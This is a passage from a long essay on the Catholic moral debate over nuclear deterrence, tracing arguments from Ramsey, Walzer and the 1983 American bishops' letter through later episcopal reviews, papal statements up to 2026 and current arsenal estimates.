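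Walzer doubted that any of Ramsey's distinctions mattered much. He thought that collateral deaths, unspoken threats and cultivated appearances all depend on the prospect of destroyed cities, and that people should admit this. Ramsey feared the effect of that admission, arguing, much as Anscombe had about pacifism, that people who wrongly believe that everything about deterrence is wicked will "set no limits on it". Walzer agreed that this was a real danger in conventional war, but replied that a limit has to make a significant moral difference, and that empty distinctions discredit the rules of war where those rules still apply.

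His criticism of the reliance on civilian deaths and of the bluff is fair. But he dismisses ambiguity too quickly, because officers ordered never to attack a city are in a different moral position from officers waiting for an order to attack one.

### How much of this the bishops accepted

Providence reports that the American bishops' drafting committee invited Ramsey to present his thinking on just war, though the finished letter mentions him only in a note on earlier surveys of the tradition. The bishops agreed with him that nobody may intend to attack cities, but they did not adopt his claim that a government may threaten disproportionate deaths for the sake of peace. They held that deterrence may not include an intention to violate proportionality, which excludes such a threat if the government means to carry it out.

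Whether they needed his argument from ambiguity is less clear. McGray sets out four claims that seem to follow from the letter or from the usual account of deterrence:

- It is wrong to use nuclear weapons as American strategy threatens to use them.
- If that use is wrong, it is wrong to intend it.
- Keeping the deterrent is permissible only if intending that use is permissible.
- Keeping some form of the present deterrent is permissible.

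These cannot all be true. McGray concludes that the bishops must deny that keeping the deterrent requires the intention. On his reading, the United States could intend only the very few attacks that might be permissible, such as one on a Siberian base by the Arctic Ocean, but its enemies would know that its leaders might do much more under the pressure of an attack.

McGray thinks this explains some of the letter's advice. The bishops opposed the MX, a large land-based missile, and wanted NATO to move nuclear weapons away from places that an invader would quickly overrun. In both cases commanders might have to fire at once or lose the weapons, so deploying them this way looks like deciding in advance to use them. The bishops themselves said they opposed the MX because it was destabilising, so McGray is reconstructing their view. McGray also admits that adopting this view would change American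 policy, which at best put off the decision to retaliate.

McGray's version is weaker than Ramsey's, in which the government has sincerely ruled out attacks on cities. McGray says no one could morally intend such an attack, but he leaves the final decision to the president and others down the chain of command. Kenny would say they are keeping murder as an option.

McGray partly concedes this when he calls the deterrent a proximate occasion of sin, a situation in which people are likely to do something gravely wrong. *Nuclear Deterrents, Intention and Scandal*, an article on the Catholic debate, explains that remaining in such a situation is sinful only if some alternative is not equally an occasion of sin. But the article says this does not settle the matter, because some of the acts involved are absolutely wrong, whatever the alternatives.

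J. Bryan Hehir, a priest and spokesman for the letter, said the bishops had left "a centimeter of ambiguity" about the use of nuclear weapons, because they had not condemned every use in principle. Quinlan thought that if the bishops meant to be ambiguous, this was a serious fault, because ambiguity on such a central point is not the same as honestly admitting uncertainty. *Waiting for Armageddon* (2020) is more favourable, arguing that the bishops' position leaves "just enough ambiguity" to make deterrence credible.

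Hehir's centimetre of ambiguity is too narrow to support that argument. It concerns whether any nuclear attack could be right, and it might allow only small strikes on isolated military targets. The threat of losing a remote base would hardly deter an enemy prepared to start a nuclear war. Such an enemy would be deterred by the chance that American leaders would ignore the bishops and do something much worse, which is the fear Ramsey described. The bishops' acceptance of deterrence seems to depend on that fear, but they never said whether a government may rely on it.

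## Deciding whether a deterrent may be accepted for a time

In September 1979 Cardinal John Krol of Philadelphia testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in favour of SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. He spoke for the American bishops, who three years earlier had condemned even threatening to attack civilians. The treaty would have left both countries able to destroy each other's cities, so he had to explain how the bishops could tolerate such an arsenal.

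In Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, J. Brian Benestad quotes his answer that Catholics could tolerate possession as the lesser of two evils while negotiations moved towards phasing out deterrence. If hope of phasing it out disappeared, the Church would "almost certainly" have to condemn possession as well as use. Archbishop Peter Gerety of Newark had told the same committee in 1976 that deterrence was questionable unless people treated it as "an interim expedient".

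Krol's condition has an obvious weakness, because negotiations need two parties. A critic in Crisis Magazine's *The Morality of Deterrence* pointed out that an unscrupulous enemy could end America's moral permission to keep its weapons simply by refusing to negotiate. Diplomats also sometimes need to threaten to break off talks to make progress.

Hollenbach, in *Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear War*, thought Krol essentially right but wanted a condition that would guide actual decisions. If negotiations broke down, he argued, the Church should object to the policies that had caused the breakdown instead of condemning possession in general. He proposed that any new policy must make nuclear war less likely than the present policy does and must also make arms reduction more likely. This improves on Krol's position because it holds a government answerable for its own conduct.

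Hollenbach applied his tests to NATO's decision of December 1979 to put 572 new missiles in Western Europe. NATO had offered to bargain these missiles away, so the plan seemed to satisfy Krol's condition. But 108 of them were Pershing IIs, which could hit Moscow within five or six minutes of launch. Hollenbach feared that the Soviet Union would respond by letting computers fire its own missiles on warning of an attack, and he concluded that the plan did not pass. The example also shows how hard his second test is to apply in advance, because in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to scrap these missiles and their Soviet counterparts. Both tests also compare a new policy with the existing one, so they do not show that the existing deterrent was permissible to begin with.

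### The papal sentence of 1982

Later Catholic statements rely on a sentence from a message to a United Nations session on disarmament. Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, the Vatican's secretary of state, read it aloud in French on 11 June 1982. According to Crisis Magazine (1982), the press gallery was almost empty and the main American newspapers ignored the speech.

John Paul II (1982), in *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*, judged that "in current conditions" deterrence "based on balance" may "still be judged morally acceptable". He accepted it only "as a step on the way toward a progressive disarmament", and "certainly not as an end in itself".

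"In current conditions" ties the judgment to facts the pope described elsewhere in the message. The great powers distrusted each other, and there was no world authority to protect them. Anyone who cites the sentence to defend a later arsenal therefore has to check whether those facts still hold.

The condition "based on balance" rules out seeking superiority. The pope quoted his predecessor Paul VI, who had observed that each side in a balance of power wants a small margin over the other for fear of falling behind. So the pope was permitting something he thought tended to turn into an arms race. The condition also doesn't fit some nuclear states well. French governments described their deterrent as a way for the weak to deter the strong, and never claimed to balance the Soviet Union.

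The phrase "not as an end in itself" rules out treating deterrence as a permanent arrangement. In August 1982 the pope told a meeting of scientists that the logic of deterrence could not be a final goal, or even a secure way of protecting peace.

A deterrent is "a step on the way" only if there is actual movement toward disarmament. The pope wanted negotiated reductions that were balanced, simultaneous and internationally controlled, including reductions in conventional weapons. He did not say how fast they had to come, or what a government should do if it made honest offers and its adversary refused them all.

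The phrase "may still be judged morally acceptable" permits deterrence without praising it. "Still" suggests that the permission could end, and in the next sentence the pope called deterrence a "minimum" with which nobody should be satisfied. Krol thought "acceptable" was too approving and respectfully suggested "tolerable", by which he meant passively living with something unsatisfactory for the sake of a greater good.

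The Jesuit Francis Winters (1984) pointed out in *After Tension, Detente* that the pope did not say whether a government may threaten or intend to use its weapons. Winters even thought the pope's sentence might cover only conventional deterrence. That seems unlikely, since the pope had just been discussing the "balance of terror", but Winters is right about threats and intentions, so quoting this message cannot settle the argument from intention.

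### Three drafts and a meeting in Rome

A committee of five bishops under Joseph Bernardin, soon to be archbishop of Chicago, was already writing the American letter. *I. Sources*, a bibliography of the debate, dates the first draft to 11 June 1982, the day of Casaroli's speech. The committee therefore had to rely on Krol, whose argument it adopted.

In the second draft, of October 1982, the bishops added the pope's sentence. They condemned both the use of strategic nuclear weapons and the declared intent to use them, but tolerated the deterrent because any actual use would be a greater evil. Crisis Magazine's *The Phenomenon of Rhetoric* pointed out that they also misquoted Krol, dropping "almost" from his warning and so turning a strong prediction about the Church's teaching into a certainty.

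Benestad objected that the committee was citing John Paul II for a position he had not taken. The pope called a certain kind of deterrence acceptable, while the committee called deterrence wrong but tolerable. This is a fair reading of the two texts, and the final letter had to resolve whether deterrence was acceptable or a wrong to be tolerated.

Nearly three hundred bishops debated the second draft for four days in November. Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* reports that Krol wanted a clearer statement of a nation's right to resist aggression. Archbishop Raymond Hunthausen of Seattle, on the opposite side of the debate, was refusing to pay half his income tax in protest at military spending and had called the Trident missile submarine based near his city "the Auschwitz of Puget Sound".

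On 18 and 19 January 1983 the American bishops met European bishops and Vatican officials in Rome. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bishops end Vatican talks on A-arms pastoral letter*, Bernardin told reporters that everyone agreed on principles and differed only over how to apply them. The Press' *Catholic bishops end their N-summit* (1983) placed the English and Scottish bishops closer to the Americans. First use of nuclear weapons was an especially sensitive issue for West Germans, who expected to be on the front line. A critic in Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Germany to U.S. Bishops* complained that the Americans were adopting an old Soviet demand, and that this would weaken German faith in American protection and make West Germany easier to intimidate.

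According to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*, the pope also asked the committee that month to separate official Church teaching from its practical applications, and to note that the Soviet Union did not accept the Church's moral authority. The first request helps to explain why the bishops took such care in the final letter to specify how much authority their statements carried.

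The Reagan administration also got the bishops to acknowledge its interest in arms control and to record that it opposed targeting civilian populations. The second change affected the moral argument. In the October draft the bishops had treated American policy as containing a wrongful intention, so they could at most tolerate it. Once they had accepted, at least in principle, that the government did not target civilians as such, they could speak of accepting deterrence. They approved the letter in Chicago on 3 May 1983 by 238 votes to 9.

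### What the bishops accepted

In paragraph 186, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops gave deterrence "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance" but said it could not be an adequate long-term basis for peace. They then set three criteria.

Deterrence must exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. This rules out planning for a long series of strikes and counterstrikes, or for "prevailing" in a nuclear war, because such plans encourage people to think the consequences would be tolerable. Read strictly, it also rules out permanent reliance on nuclear threats to deter a conventional invasion. The bishops allowed NATO to make such threats only while it built up another defence.

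Under the second criterion, sufficiency, a state may have enough weapons to deter nuclear use but may not seek superiority. The critic in *The Morality of Deterrence* replied that deterrence depends on the enemy's psychology, and that some enemies might be deterred only by superiority. This is possible, but two rivals cannot both be superior. If both reasoned this way, neither would ever have enough weapons, and the result would be the arms race that Paul VI described.

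The bishops also required progress towards disarmament. They wanted people to judge each new weapon or change of strategy by whether it made disarmament more or less likely. This test is easier to apply than the pope's general phrase, but it covers only changes. A government that bought no new weapons, kept the same strategy and negotiated nothing for thirty years would pass it, although it would not be using deterrence as a step towards disarmament.

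From these criteria the bishops drew three objections to current proposals. They opposed missiles that were vulnerable to attack but could quickly destroy the other side's protected missiles, since such weapons seem useful mainly for striking first. They opposed planning for a capacity to fight nuclear wars that went beyond deterrence. And they opposed anything that blurred the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons and so made nuclear use easier to begin. In paragraph 191 they recommended:

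- immediate agreements, which both sides could verify, to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons systems
- deep negotiated cuts in both superpowers' arsenals, especially in destabilising weapons
- a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests
- the removal of short-range nuclear weapons whose dangers outweighed their deterrent value
- the removal of nuclear weapons from places that an enemy would probably overrun early in a war
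- stronger command and control, to prevent accidental or unauthorised use

The bishops did not tell the government to keep only the weapons it could justly use. McGray thinks they left this out deliberately, because it would have come close to asking for unilateral disarmament. They therefore accepted, for a time, an arsenal whose planned use they believed would probably be disproportionate. It is hard to say what sort of moral judgment this acceptance is.

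### Approval, toleration or time to leave

The bishops may have approved of a limited deterrent. The lay Catholic writer Michael Novak took roughly this view of deterrence. McCormick reports his argument that a system of weapons has a purpose independent of the wishes of the people who run it, and that the purpose of a system for preventing nuclear war is good. McCormick replied that people give the system its purpose, and that those who maintain a system "ready for use" must themselves be ready to use it. Novak's view would also leave unclear why the bishops wanted to get rid of deterrence. Its danger might be a reason to replace it eventually, but they wrote as though relying on it were itself morally unsatisfactory.

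Krol thought the deterrent was an evil that people may tolerate for a while to avoid a worse one. This explains the urgency and matches the second draft. But Germain Grisez objected that Krol had perverted the traditional idea of toleration. In Catholic moral thought, a ruler may tolerate an evil when suppressing it would do more harm. Thomas Aquinas, following Augustine, gave the example of prostitution, which a government might decline to forbid. But the ruler in such cases is tolerating an evil that other people commit. A man cannot tolerate his own adultery because ending the affair would cause worse trouble. If a nation intends to kill the innocent, its leaders are in the same position as the adulterer, and they should stop.

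The objection is strong, but it applies to wrongful intentions, not to every danger that a person helps to maintain. Winters relied on this distinction. Like Connery, he thought that possession could deter without any intention of use, so the government would only be tolerating a risk. John Langan answered that a settled intention never to use the weapons would make them "literally useless as well as irrational and needlessly provocative". That fits badly with Langan's own view that a government should fear its adversary's moral lapses. Winters's proposal is more vulnerable to the objection that made Ramsey give up the bluff than to Langan's, since the crews, too, would have to have no intention of using the weapons.

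Someone might instead argue that bishops who decline to condemn a government's deterrent are tolerating another party's wrong, as Aquinas allowed, since they do not deter anybody themselves. Francis Meehan, another Catholic theologian in McCormick's survey, similarly thought bishops could properly urge unilateral disarmament within the Church but could not realistically demand it of governments. This may explain why a bishop would speak cautiously in public. But it does not settle whether a Catholic president or submarine officer may take part in deterrence, and the bishops were writing for such people too.

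McGray offers the most promising reply, which is that accepting a deterrent for a time gives its holders time to stop doing wrong. He imagines two enemies who, through past foolishness, stand pointing guns at each other in a small room full of children. If one lowers his gun, he and the children near him will almost certainly die. If both keep their guns raised indefinitely, one will eventually break. Each must therefore work desperately to find a way for both to disarm together, and may keep his gun raised in the meantime.

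McGray's example works well for the weapons but less well for the intention to use them against cities. Dismantling the weapons takes time and may be dangerous for one country to do alone, and the quickest way out of a terrible position is not always the best. But the gunman can decide at once never to shoot through the children, even while his gun stays up. Leaders can likewise immediately give up the intention to destroy cities, and they can change war plans and orders much faster than they can negotiate a treaty. So a government may have time to reduce its arsenal, but Grisez's objection still applies if it keeps plans to destroy cities while it waits for disarmament.

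McCormick took a similar position in wording he suggested to the bishops' staff in July 1982. He called possession "at best only tolerable" and added that it might not even be that. His conditions included "a firm resolve never to use" the weapons and immediate work to abolish them. He also warned that if the government took no steps of its own, unilateral disarmament might soon become the only acceptable choice. The final letter omits both this warning and the demand for a resolve never to use the weapons.

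### Too strict and too lenient

Critics on one side thought the bishops had made deterrence impossible. Krauthammer accused them of accepting deterrence while opposing "what it takes to make deterrence work". The critic in *The Morality of Deterrence* feared that an enemy who knew Americans felt bound never to use nuclear weapons could blackmail them without firing a shot. Novak's *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age*, a lay Catholic reply to the bishops' early drafts, argued that nuclear weapons can also be used to intimidate, as when superior nuclear force obliged the Soviet Union to abandon its project in Cuba. Novak thought preventing such intimidation was also a moral duty.

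These critics were right that the bishops said little in the second draft about what a nuclear-armed aggressor might do to a country that could not retaliate. The criticism applies less to the final letter. In paragraph 174, the bishops named two dangers, nuclear war and the loss of nations' independence, and treated a balance of forces as a way to guard against both. But a need for protection cannot make an intention to murder permissible, and the critics did not show that it could.

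Others thought the letter far too lenient. The Benedictine sister Joan Chittister had wanted the bishops to say "a clear no" to the possession and manufacture of nuclear weapons. Bishop Leroy Matthiesen of Amarillo held that possessing the weapons was the same as threatening to use them. In paragraphs 197 and 198, the bishops admitted that "many strong voices" in their own ranks opposed deterrence. These colleagues pointed out that deterrence had not led to substantial disarmament, and warned that governments might use even a conditional acceptance to justify building more weapons.

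A Church of England working party, which included a Catholic moral theologian, took the stricter view in 1982 and recommended that Britain give up its own deterrent. Its members accepted that this might mean defeat by someone with fewer scruples, but thought a Christian should prefer that risk, because the question was less whether people would die for their beliefs than "whether we will kill for them". The Church's general synod rejected the recommendation in February 1983. The report is persuasive about what a person may risk for himself, but less so about what a government may risk, because a government's decision would also expose millions of people who had never agreed to the danger.

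### The European bishops

The French bishops approved *Gagner la paix* ("Winning the Peace") at Lourdes in November 1983. CESEDEN's *Ganar la paz* (1984), a Spanish military translation, has them describing deterrence as an emergency solution, eminently provisional. They agreed with the Americans on this but justified accepting deterrence differently. They admitted that France, with its small and undiversified arsenal, targeted cities, and that the Second Vatican Council had condemned attacks on cities. But they argued that "threat is not use", and that a country forced to choose between surrender and a counter-threat may choose the lesser evil "without claiming to make a virtue of it".

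Winters objected that a sincere threat would be wrong by the argument from intention, and that if the whole chain of command knew the threat was a bluff, Moscow would know too. If only the president and prime minister knew, the bishops were telling everyone else that they could prepare for mass destruction in good conscience.

This is right as a criticism of the letter, in which the French bishops did not say which kind of threat they meant. They could have defended it better with Kavka's argument that forming a terrible intention may be right when it prevents the thing intended, but they would then have had to reject openly the principle that the American bishops had kept in paragraph 178. One French bishop, Jacques Gaillot of Evreux, published an article in *Le Monde* that month explaining why he had voted against the text.

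The West German bishops had published their much longer letter in April. Winters read one passage as accepting the nuclear threat while ruling out any use, but the bishops partly supported flexible response, so it is doubtful that they ruled out every use. They called it "morally intolerable" to threaten mass destruction that one must never carry out, and added that people regard the threat as particularly effective in preventing war. This sounds more like an uncomfortable description of the strategy than a defence of it.

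The Dutch bishops took the position closest to Winters's own. The table compares these verdicts with those of the Scottish and American bishops.

| Bishops | Use | Threat or intention | Keeping the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 1982 | Condemned all use | Condemned threats of use | Did not call for immediate unilateral dismantling |
| West Germany, April 1983 | Disputed | Called an unusable threat intolerable but reported it as effective | Accepted for a time |
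| United States, May 1983 | Condemned attacks on cities and any first use | Condemned intending to kill the innocent | Accepted on conditions |
| Netherlands, May 1983 | Condemned all use | Approved no threats | Allowed until both sides reduced |
| France, November 1983 | Condemned attacks on cities | Did not think the threat obviously wrong | Accepted for a time as a lesser evil |

Winters found a "striking consensus" because no conference had approved any use of nuclear weapons and none had demanded that its side disarm immediately and unilaterally. But the conferences agreed mostly on conclusions. The Dutch and French conferences both let governments keep the weapons, though they disagreed about whether a government may threaten a nuclear attack that it must never carry out.

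### The Methodist bishops and Ramsey's answer

In 1986 the United Methodist bishops in the United States published *In Defense of Creation*, in which they went further than their Catholic counterparts. They rejected any use of nuclear weapons and refused to give deterrence the Church's blessing, even temporarily. But they did not ask the United States to disarm alone, and allowed it to keep its weapons for a strictly limited time while the nuclear states reduced theirs together. They justified this by an "ethic of reciprocity" meant to replace mutual terror with growing trust.

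The Methodists' position differs from conditional acceptance less than it seems to. During those years the weapons would still deter, whatever justification their owners gave, and the Methodists would face the same questions about the crews and their orders. But a government could not quote them as having accepted deterrence.

Ramsey, himself a Methodist, answered in *Speak Up for Just War or Pacifism* (1988). He wanted the bishops to decide which of the two traditions they were speaking for. A pacifist rejects nuclear weapons because he rejects all war, so he doesn't have to explain how a state should defend itself, but someone who thinks some wars are just has to say which forces a state may have and what it may do with them. Ramsey's demand is reasonable, because pacifists and just-war thinkers can agree in condemning nuclear war without settling what a government should do next year with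 the weapons it already has.

### Walzer's appeal to supreme emergency

Michael Walzer rejected the search for a morally innocent deterrent. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he agreed that it is wrong to threaten, and intend, an act that would be wrong to carry out, and he thought nuclear deterrence does this. He still defended deterrence for the time being, using an argument he had first applied to the British bombing of German cities.

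Walzer held that a political community may break the rule against killing the innocent in a supreme emergency, when the danger is both imminent and of an extraordinary kind. A Nazi victory would have been such a danger, and for a time after the fall of France, Britain had hardly any way to strike at Germany except by bombing its cities. He thought this might justify the early raids but not the later ones, including the one on Dresden, because by then Germany was no longer close to winning. Even in a real emergency, those who order the killing do something wrong that they have to do, and they bear the guilt.

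Walzer argued that nuclear weapons have made supreme emergency a permanent condition. A state without a deterrent risks blackmail and domination by a nuclear enemy, and he saw no practical alternative in a world of sovereign states suspicious of one another. He considered the threat evil, but its purpose is to prevent a nuclear attack that would be so much worse that the threat seems defensible. He added that necessity is never a stable position, and that governments must look for ways out and accept some risk to take them.

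In practice, Walzer's position is very close to the bishops' conditional acceptance. He answers Grisez more directly than Krol could, because he never pretends that the nation is tolerating someone else's evil. But the bishops could not adopt his argument, because they wrote that Catholic teaching requires people to refuse moral evil, in intention as well as in deed, even when their own survival or their families' is at stake. Anscombe's prohibition has no exception for emergencies either, since she thought that a rule against murder has to hold when murder would be most useful.

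Walzer's defence of deterrence is also difficult to justify on his own terms. His exception for Britain was narrow because the danger was imminent and would pass. A danger that lasts for decades is not imminent in the same sense, and if a permanent emergency can justify a permanent readiness to massacre civilians, little remains of the rule against killing them. Walzer tried to limit the exception by requiring governments to seek a way out of deterrence. His defence, like the bishops' acceptance, therefore depends on whether governments are really trying to find one.

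## Checking whether the conditions of acceptance still hold

In 1983 the American bishops accepted nuclear deterrence on condition that governments kept nuclear weapons only to prevent nuclear use, aimed at sufficiency and made progress towards disarmament. Whether governments meet these conditions is largely a matter of fact, so checking them means examining arsenals, war plans and negotiations. The bishops did this twice in the next ten years.

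### The reviews of 1988 and 1993

In June 1988 about 250 bishops met at Collegeville, Minnesota, and reaffirmed their conditional acceptance of deterrence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). They could point to the previous year's agreement to scrap intermediate-range missiles, but the American and Soviet arsenals were still vast. In Stars and Stripes' *Bishops OK nuclear policy report* (1988), Bishop Jerome Hanus of St. Cloud said there had been some progress, but not enough. Thomas Gumbleton, an auxiliary bishop of Detroit who led the peace group Pax Christi USA, wanted the conference to call deterrence immoral. He estimated that 50 to 60 of the 280 bishops present agreed with him.

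Hanus's remark shows how vague the third criterion was. The bishops had asked for progress without saying how much or how soon, so people could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the government had met the criterion.

The National Conference of Catholic Bishops (1988), in *Excerpts from Report on the Challenge of Peace and Policy Developments 1983-1988*, also considered whether technology offered an alternative to deterrence. In March 1983 President Reagan had proposed defences that would shoot down Soviet missiles. Supporters called the plan morally superior to deterrence because it would protect people instead of threatening them. The bishops replied that the plan must be judged by its means and consequences as well as its aim. Some defences might fail against a full first strike but stop the weaker retaliation of an enemy who had already been hit, which would make striking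 first more tempting. The bishops accepted research on such defences but opposed deploying them.

The bishops also recalled a 1976 Vatican statement that a move beyond deterrence should not leave the world in more danger than before. They applied this rule to missile defence, but it applies equally to a proposal to give up nuclear weapons overnight.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the bishops had to ask whether the arsenal built to deter it was still justified. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Excerpts on Building Cooperative Security Special Problems from the Harvest of Justice* (1993) reports that some people thought the acceptance of deterrence was still valid, because governments had made significant cuts and needed at least some of the remaining weapons against existing threats. Others wanted to withdraw it because the nuclear powers seemed unwilling to eliminate their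 weapons. They also asked how a country could tell others to do without nuclear weapons while judging its own to be morally necessary.

The bishops kept the judgment of 1983 and made it stricter. They asked the United States to pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and dropped their earlier allowance for NATO to build up another defence. They rejected any use of nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear threats. They wanted the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons to be "a policy goal" as well as an ideal. They also said nuclear powers could justify their deterrents only if they helped build an international order that protected states without nuclear weapons.

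They still set no deadline. They noted that more than 10,000 nuclear weapons would remain in the world even after the United States and Russia had carried out START I and START II. A government could dismantle a few warheads a year, say that it favoured eventual elimination, and claim indefinitely to be making progress towards it.

### The bishops who withdrew their acceptance

In June 1998, on the fifteenth anniversary of *The Challenge of Peace*, a group of American bishops concluded in Pax Christi USA's *The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence* (1998) that the moral legitimacy of the deterrent was "now lacking". One copy is headed "75 U.S. Catholic bishops", but the number in the press release is 73. The bishops spoke for themselves and not for the bishops' conference, and about a third had retired. Several, including Gumbleton, Hunthausen and Matthiesen, had opposed deterrence from the start.

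The Pax Christi bishops kept the 1983 letter's demands that the weapons should only prevent nuclear use and that deterrence should be a step towards disarmament, but they replaced sufficiency with the demand that deterrence should be an interim policy. The 1983 letter already says that deterrence cannot be an adequate long-term basis for peace, but making this a condition changes the test. A government that cut its arsenal to a few hundred warheads and planned to keep them for ever would satisfy the rule of sufficiency but fail the Pax Christi bishops' condition.

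They found that the United States met none of the three conditions:

- The Department of Energy was planning to spend $60 billion over about twelve years on maintaining and developing nuclear weapons, and its timetable ran to 2065. The bishops took this as proof that deterrence had become permanent.
- A presidential directive of 1997, which the press had partly reported, gave nuclear weapons the further tasks of deterring chemical attacks and states without nuclear weapons. Deterrence therefore no longer served only to prevent nuclear use.
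- The United States and the former Soviet republics had eliminated part of their stockpiles, but the United States had no policy of eliminating them entirely.

The evidence about chemical weapons is the strongest, because the government had plainly adopted a purpose that the bishops had rejected in 1993. The spending is harder to interpret. Part of the money was for simulating nuclear tests on computers, which reduces the need to explode real weapons and arguably made the test ban that the bishops had been requesting since 1983 easier to accept. A 67-year timetable is much harder to reconcile with an interim policy.

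In a statement published by Pax Christi USA, the bishops also wrote that deterrence "has always included the intention to use the weapons" if it failed, and they held that no use could be justified. The first claim does not fit well with the rest of their argument. If both claims are true, the argument from intention condemns the deterrent of 1983 as well as that of 1998, and the bishops would have had to say that their earlier acceptance was a mistake, rather than that it had been right and had since lapsed.

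### The Holy See turns against possession

The same two arguments appeared in the Vatican's statements sixteen years later. In a message to Austria's December 2014 conference in Vienna on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, Pope Francis said that nuclear deterrence "cannot be the basis for an ethics of fraternity and peaceful coexistence" (Vatican Radio, 2014). His representative in Geneva, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi (2014), stressed in *Statement by the Holy See at the Vienna Conference* that the weapons are also a problem for states that do not have them, including allies that rely on another country's deterrent.

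The Holy See, the Church's central government, also submitted a longer paper, *Nuclear Disarmament: Time for Abolition*. *Catholic Morality and Nuclear Abolition* (2015), a fact sheet from the IHM Sisters, a religious order, quotes the paper's call to affirm the immorality of using nuclear weapons and also "the immorality of their possession." The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet* described this as a revision of the Church's long-standing position.

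A Vatican official told the Jesuit magazine America that the Church had accepted deterrence only in a crisis and only as a step towards complete disarmament, and that decades later the nuclear powers had not met that condition, at least not fully. According to a harsher version of this argument in Nebel and Reichberg's 2015 volume, the nuclear powers never used deterrence to gain time for disarmament, but made it an essential part of their security policy, and it is now an obstacle to disarmament.

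The word "never" goes too far, because the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and by 2014 governments had got rid of most of them while still relying on deterrence. The official's "at least fully" is more accurate. But the cuts do not show that any nuclear power regarded its last few hundred warheads as temporary, and whether deterrence is a step towards something else depends on those.

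The paper also made an argument that does not depend on how much progress anyone had made. The National Catholic Reporter quotes its proposal "to question the distinction between possession and use". The argument was that officials of nuclear states accept responsibility for using the weapons if deterrence fails, and that "what is intended is mass destruction". Kenny and Grisez had made a similar case in the 1980s, and a government that aims only at military forces would give the same reply to both. The paper listed "collateral damage", which is by definition unintended, among the results. To condemn every deterrent in this way, the Holy See would have to show that every nuclear state plans indiscriminate attacks, or rely on proportionality and the risk of escalation.

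Francis went further in his own name. In November 2017 he told a disarmament meeting at the Vatican that the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession" were to be "firmly condemned". He had just mentioned the risk that a weapon might go off by mistake, which comes from possession itself, whatever the owner intends. At Hiroshima in November 2019 he called both the use and the possession of nuclear weapons immoral. This is hard to reconcile with the judgment of 1982, since a state can hardly practise nuclear deterrence without possessing the weapons.

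In 1987 Michael Quinlan wrote that condemning almost all use of nuclear weapons while tolerating their possession was "unlikely to provide lasting support" for accepting deterrence. He hoped the Church would resolve the tension by allowing that some uses could be just, but Pope Francis resolved it by condemning possession too.

### Leo XIV and the "outdated" theory

Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, questioned just-war theory itself in his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter. *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, is mainly about artificial intelligence, but its fifth chapter deals with war. In paragraph 192, Leo wrote that people had too often used just-war theory to justify any kind of war, and that the theory was "now outdated", though "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". He also called it an error to believe that deterrence is indispensable.

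Taken literally, the sentence about just-war theory would be a problem for every side in this debate. The American bishops used rules from that theory both to condemn attacks on cities and to accept deterrence within limits. If the theory has been abandoned, it is not obvious what supports either judgment.

Critics did take it more or less literally. Word on Fire's *'Magnifica Humanitas' and the Just War Theory* describes Leo as stepping away from nearly two thousand years of Church history and from Augustine, whose religious order he belongs to. Leo supported the word "outdated" only with a footnote citing one of Francis's encyclicals. Phil Lawler (2026), in *No, the just-war tradition is not 'outdated'*, was also dismayed, but acknowledged that earlier popes had said similar things. In 1948 Pius XII had said that the theory of war as "an apt and proportionate means of solving international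 conflicts" was out of date.

Pius's wording suggests a narrower reading of Leo, in which a government uses war as an instrument of policy when it goes to war to settle a dispute, but not when it resists an invasion. Gregory Reichberg told katolsk.no (2026) that readers have to ask what the encyclical means by "war". The National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* set the paragraph beside the Second Vatican Council's text, which already contrasted military action for a people's just defence with attempts to subjugate other nations.

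Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* offers better evidence for the narrower reading, pointing out that Leo himself uses just-war criteria in the encyclical to analyse new military technology. His remarks to journalists in early June 2026 also support it. America (2026) reports him saying that the theory came from centuries when people "couldn't imagine the weapons" that now exist. But he also said that the war in Iran did not meet the theory's criteria, which he could not consistently say if he thought they no longer applied. He had a recent example of politicians using the theory as a licence for war, since Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson had both appealed to it in answering his criticism of those who "launch bombs".

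Leo therefore seems to have rejected a habit of justifying wars rather than the limits on fighting them. On this reading, the ban on destroying cities still holds, because even strict self-defence needs limits on whom the defender may attack and how much harm he may do, and discrimination and proportionality set those limits.

Deterrence may be harder to justify if Leo allows force only for self-defence "in the strictest sense". Retaliation meant to punish an attacker would then seem to fall outside the exception, because it comes after the enemy's strike has landed. A strike on missiles the enemy has not yet fired might still count as defence, but only if it was discriminate and proportionate.

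In July 2026 the Holy See Press Office's *Disarmata e disarmante* (2026) announced the first anthology of Leo XIV's addresses on peace. In the book's foreword, *Peace is built through disarmament, not nuclear weapons*, Leo wrote that disarmament generates peace and atomic weapons do not. He thought this had seemed clear in the decades when governments were reducing their arsenals, but that a new arms race had obscured it. He did not mention the judgment of 1982, but his description of the facts is directly relevant to its conditions.

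### Arsenals and negotiations in 2026

In *World nuclear forces*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 over the year, to 9,745. The number deployed on missiles and at aircraft bases rose by about 100, to 4,012, partly because the researchers had reassessed Russia's deployments. They expect that new warheads may soon enter stockpiles faster than governments dismantle old ones.

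The bishops wanted disarmament in order to reduce the danger of war, so the number of usable weapons is the better measure of progress. By that measure, the nuclear states were moving away from disarmament.

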